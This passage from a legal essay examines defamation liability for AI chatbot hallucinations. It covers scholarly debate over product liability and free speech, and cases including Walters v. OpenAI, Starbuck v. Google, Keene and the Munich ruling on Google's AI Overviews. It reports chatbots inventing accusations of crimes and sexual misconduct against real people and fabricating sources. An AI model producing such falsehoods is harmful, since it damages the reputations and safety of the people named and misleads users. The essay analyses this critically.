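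### Suing over a defective product

The law professor Nina Brown would rely on product liability law more heavily than Volokh does. In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), she argues that it is hard to attribute the state of mind libel law requires to a chatbot or its developers. She suggests that product liability could either help courts decide whether a libel defendant was at fault or give the victim a separate claim. According to Margot Kaminski's review for Jotwell, Brown's examples of defective design include training a model on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accuracy and failing to test the system.

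The choice between these two uses matters a great deal to public figures. Volokh uses the comparison with products only to explain negligence, so a public figure would still have to prove actual malice. A separate product claim might let a public figure recover for ChatGPT's first false answer. Kaminski calls this "a sort of hack" to avoid the actual malice requirement and doubts that the Supreme Court would allow it. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), a case about threats, the Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind so that people would not be afraid to say things that are lawful but close to unlawful. Kaminski thinks the decision leaves some room for Nina Brown's approach.

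The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Jerry Falwell's suit over the magazine parody is a bigger obstacle. Falwell also claimed damages for emotional distress, and the Court held that he could not use that claim to get around the actual malice rule. A plaintiff who sues over harm to reputation but calls it a product defect would probably meet the same objection. Nina Brown's approach is therefore more promising for private figures, who can already win by proving negligence.

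### Is AI output protected speech?

These constitutional limits matter only if the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that this output is not anyone's protected speech. He reasons that an AI system has no constitutional rights, and that its creators don't use it to express their own message because they design it to be able to produce almost any message, including opinions they would reject. He compares them to parents, whose child's words are not the parents' own expression. An answer is also not the speech of the user who asked for it, in his view.

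Salib is mainly concerned with safety laws, but his argument would also affect libel. The Supreme Court created the fault rules in Sullivan and Gertz to avoid discouraging valuable speech by people with First Amendment rights. Salib argues that this reason does not apply when the speaker has no such rights. The Constitution would then not require even a public official to prove actual malice, and a state could allow recovery for negligence or without any fault. States also have their own fault rules, so this change would not happen automatically.

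Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, replies that companies shape their programs' output by choosing the training data and adjusting the model, much as a publisher sets a newspaper's direction. He puts more weight on users, who have a right to receive information and often use chatbots to prepare their own speech. The First Amendment already protects readers' access to foreign propaganda and to the works of dead authors, who have no constitutional rights either. He acknowledges that four Supreme Court justices have questioned whether AI decisions deserve the same protection as human ones, though they were discussing content moderation.

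Salib also accepts that users have a right to listen, but he thinks it provides weaker protection, especially for falsehoods, which are of little use to someone looking for the truth. That is fair for the false statements themselves, but a company that fears liability for every error may also withhold true statements that users have an interest in hearing.

### Too much liability or too little?

In the Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh warns that a few strong claims over invented quotations could lead to many weaker ones, each expensive to defend even if the company wins. Juries might side with an injured person against a large corporation, and may struggle to judge between experts who disagree about software. Companies might respond by limiting what their programs generate about real people. If insurers refused to cover the risk,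 the richest companies could pay for their own losses, but new competitors might stay out of the market.

His main reply is that the same is true of other products. The law does not exempt makers of driverless cars from liability in order to encourage innovation, and the threat of liability gives companies a reason to develop safer designs. He quotes Justice Byron White's remark that other businesses "must pay for the damage they cause as a cost of doing business".

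But Volokh sees two weaknesses in the comparison. Physical injury is arguably more serious than damage to reputation, so the law might reasonably limit negligent design claims to physical harm and property damage. And a reporter can take extra care over a story about a private person, knowing that politicians must prove more to win a libel suit. A chatbot may not be able to tell private people from public officials reliably, so precautions meant for the first group could also weaken its answers about the second. He calls negligence liability "a hard call". His case for liability after notice is stronger, because the company then has a specific falsehood to check and does not have to guess what a jury will think of its whole design.

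Zittrain predicted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government* (2026) that AI companies would argue, as social media platforms have, that they could not afford to run their services if they were responsible for everything those services produced.

Goldberg finds most of Volokh's analysis persuasive but has the opposite worry, thinking "the more reasonable fear may be too little" liability. He cites the difficulty of proving harm and modern courts' greater willingness to limit what juries can award. Courts and legislatures spent much of the twentieth century abolishing immunities from tort claims, but Goldberg thinks they are now comfortable granting them. Volokh reprinted this criticism in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"* without disputing it.

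## What have courts decided so far?

OpenAI won the earliest ChatGPT libel suit that Volokh knew of on every ground the judge considered, which gives Goldberg's worry some support. But the plaintiff had admitted he had suffered no harm. Volokh had counted nine such claims in US courts by July 2026, and some later plaintiffs have much better evidence.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows and is a spokesperson for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The foundation had sued the attorney general of Washington state for allegedly harassing it over its politics. Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand and a member of the foundation's board, was researching that lawsuit and asked ChatGPT to summarise it.

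According to a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl first pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. When he then gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT answered that it had no internet connection and could not open documents. Riehl kept trying, and eventually it generated a summary in which the lawsuit accused Walters, supposedly the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, of embezzling its money. Riehl already had a copy of the real complaint and established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. According to the ABA Journal, he never published it.

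Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, Judge Cason granted the company summary judgment, a ruling without trial because no material fact is in real dispute. She gave three grounds, each enough on its own to end the case.

Cason's first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, the test is whether a reader could reasonably understand a statement as describing "actual facts". Cason applied it to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. ChatGPT had just told him that it could not open the link, and its training data ended before the foundation sued. OpenAI warned users in its terms not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce what Cason called "flat-out fictional responses".

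This conflicts with Volokh's view of disclaimers, though much of the reasoning depends on facts specific to Riehl. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant has no court document to compare with the answer, and probably gets no warning that the program can't look the person up. But the terms of use apply to everyone, so if they were enough on their own to defeat a claim, almost nobody could win a case like this.

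The second ground was fault. Walters had to show what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken and that OpenAI had not taken them, but he offered no evidence of either. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. He argued instead that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would impose strict liability, making a developer liable for every error "no matter the care it took".

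She also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights. He had acknowledged an audience of 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment of his show. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false.

Neither of Volokh's routes to liability was really tested, because Walters did not identify a safer design that OpenAI should have used and never asked the company to correct the statement.

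The third ground was damages. Georgia allows punitive damages for libel only if the plaintiff has requested a correction or retraction, which Walters had not done. He had also conceded under oath that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual harm. He asked for presumed damages because ChatGPT had accused him of a crime, but Cason held that his admission rebutted the presumption.

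In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman writes that Walters should have dropped the suit as soon as he made that admission. He considers the case so weak that it reveals little about when AI companies might be liable. He also sees a problem with measuring OpenAI against industry standards. A company that large more or less sets the standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may not be able to afford to.

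Clay Calvert, who writes about media law for AEI, is more positive. He argues that the ruling encourages AI companies to reduce falsehoods, because OpenAI's efforts to do so helped it win. The part about negligence does encourage this, but the part about defamatory meaning may weaken the incentive, since a company that can avoid liability by printing a warning has less reason to spend money on accuracy.

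Walters is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind judges elsewhere. It also took a long time. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 and ruled against the plaintiff only after both sides had gathered evidence.

### Starbuck v. Google

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, after complaining to the company for almost two years. Most of the facts Adams set out in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) come from Starbuck's complaint, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

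In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini. Starbuck posted again later that month, and two days after that the employee wrote that she had tried unsuccessfully to help him and had resigned. Two letters he sent on July 31 and August 12, 2025, reached Google's legal department.

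The suit covers 22 statements that Google's AI tools generated after those letters, the first of them two days after the second letter. Nine accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor. Four linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. According to others, he had a criminal record, had abused an ex-wife who does not exist, or had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck alleges that the tools also made up sources. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

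Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. It also accused him of deliberately misusing its tools to make them hallucinate, and said he had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, for Reuters). Starbuck's lawyer, Krista Baughman, called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming". Because she represents him, her article on Section 230 is not a neutral account of the law.

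On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams denied Google's motion in full. Delaware courts ask only whether a plaintiff could conceivably win, a lower standard than the "plausibility" that federal courts require. She applied this standard generously to Starbuck's most unusual evidence, two supposed admissions by Google's AI.

### The chatbot's "admissions"

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. As evidence of publication, he offered this figure and two people who had approached him in 2025, a woman who asked whether the assault allegations she had seen were true and a person who believed Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to treat its AI's statements as habitually false, except for this number. Adams answered that she could not assume the AI's statements were always false, and that it was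 at least possible that the program tracked its users and had counted correctly.

He also alleges that the AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If true, this would go well beyond recklessness. Adams acknowledged that the theory was "sensational", a word Calvert (2026) repeats in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, but she would not reject it before discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other.

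Both admissions are probably very weak evidence. A chatbot that invents newspaper quotations when asked for a source can just as easily invent a precise number of users when asked for one. Google's records should show whether the figure has any basis, and Adams expected discovery to reveal how Starbuck got the answers.

The letters to the legal department are more important. A plaintiff who sues a company has to prove that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Google argued that Starbuck had not disclosed what his letters said and had sent them to lawyers, not engineers. Adams pointed out that Google had not produced the letters either. She thought the letters might have identified the same 22 statements, and that the responsible people at Google might have seen them and done nothing. She also declined to assume that Google's lawyers had no responsibility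 for what its AI publishes.

Starbuck will need to prove this later, and the dates could make that difficult. He sent both letters before Google's AI produced any of the outputs he is suing over, so the letters could have identified those accusations only if the AI had already made them. Google would not obviously know from a complaint about a Capitol riot accusation that its program was going to make up a shooting. Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal depends on the company knowing about a specific falsehood, so it is harder to apply to a general complaint that a program keeps making false statements about someone.

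On damages, Google relied on the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where courts do not presume harm from libel. Adams held that emotional distress was enough even under Tennessee law. Starbuck said he feared that someone would attack him or his family over the accusations, and alleged that the FBI was investigating several death threats against him.

### Why Walters did not help Google

Google relied heavily on Walters, both to argue that no reasonable person would believe its AI and to argue that its warnings ruled out actual malice. Adams distinguished the case in several ways:

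- Cason ruled after discovery, with evidence about exactly what Riehl had seen. Adams had only the complaint.
- The complaint did not mention any disclaimers and Google had not submitted them as an exhibit. Adams could not tell what they said, how prominent they were or who had seen them, and she refused to take Google's word for it.
- Riehl did not believe the accusation. Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed a statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory.
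- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI could have known about the error. Starbuck alleges that he warned Google repeatedly before it published the statements and that it designed its AI to defame him.

Adams did not necessarily disagree with Cason about disclaimers. Google can make the same argument again once it has evidence of what users saw.

Adams also did not decide whether Section 230 applies or whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google did not argue the first point in its motion and assumed the second for the purposes of that motion. She expressly took no position on whether Starbuck's claims would succeed. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she had "punted" on the new issues. The decision is good evidence that a public figure who complained beforehand can get as far as discovery in Delaware, but it is little evidence of who would win at trial.

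Starbuck had already sued Meta over its chatbot. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser, as Feiner recounts in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement produced no ruling on the law.

### Wolf River and Keene

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota business, alleges that Google's AI libelled it and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Walters had no such loss. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company may need to prove only negligence. So far, the parties have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a deadline, according to Volokh.

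James Keene, a former prisoner who helped the FBI and whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over its AI Overviews. He alleges that in May 2025 an overview said he was serving a life sentence without parole and cited Wikipedia, whose article did not say that. He also alleges that another overview added that he had murdered three women.

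In a January 2026 brief, Google argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking the overviews as fact, according to Mealey's. It also described the overviews as starting points for research, an argument close to the "first stab" one Volokh considered. In September Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from the AI litigation site Bot Mutiny, reports that he treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice. It also reports that he found the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Federal courts demand more of a complaint than Delaware does, so this ruling is somewhat stronger evidence that such claims can survive a motion to dismiss.

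Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. He alleges that he complained to Google several times from May 2025, that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error", and that on June 15, 2026, an overview again said he had been sentenced to life without parole. If he can prove this, it fits Volokh's theory better than anything in Walters or Starbuck, because the program repeated a claim Google had already apologised for. The theory fits some of his newer allegations less well. For example, an overview allegedly called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September 2026, which differs from the accusation he had reported. By mid-October, Google had not responded to the amended complaint.

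### The Munich ruling

The clearest decision against an AI company so far comes from Germany. On May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews that had confused two publishers with disreputable companies (LG München I, 2026). Someone had searched for one publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, charges for phone calls that never happened and frequent changes of name. It cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

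Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. German law generally requires a search engine to act only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. The court refused to extend this protection to the overviews, because Google's AI had worded and organised them itself and added claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could at least have compared the overview with those pages. The court also noted that people need search results to use the internet but don't need AI Overviews.

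The court also reasoned that protecting Google would leave a gap in the law, because the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusation. Volokh makes a similar argument about Section 230.

Google's lawyers also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a person who makes a false statement is not normally excused just because readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule when people read only the headlines on a front page. The judges also observed that the overview would be of little use if users had to check every link.

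The German rule that the court applied did not require the publishers to prove fault. They sought an order to stop the statements, not compensation, so the ruling does not show that Google would have owed them damages. The court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It rejected the publishers' request on two points. One was the statement that they worked with a particular debt collection company, which the court did not consider damaging enough to require Google to prove it.

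The court considered whether Google should have a duty to check an overview only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide because the publishers had complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form. On February 10 a search still produced a similar overview. Later versions warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed this change to machine learning, and the change is some evidence that such mix-ups can be corrected. The court still issued the injunction because Google had not given a binding promise and the old text might return.

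The judges also briefly addressed the free speech question that divides Salib and Volokh. They accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave that freedom less weight in this case because an algorithm had produced the text and the text did not express anyone's convictions. An American court that took this view would find it easier to relax the actual malice rule, though German law has no such rule and the Munich court did not discuss it.

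Vetrugno considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual (*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). If the ruling stands, it could affect every AI answer engine (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). By mid-June, Google was preparing to appeal (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). The company maintains that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That will be difficult to argue here, because none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the companies Google had confused them with.
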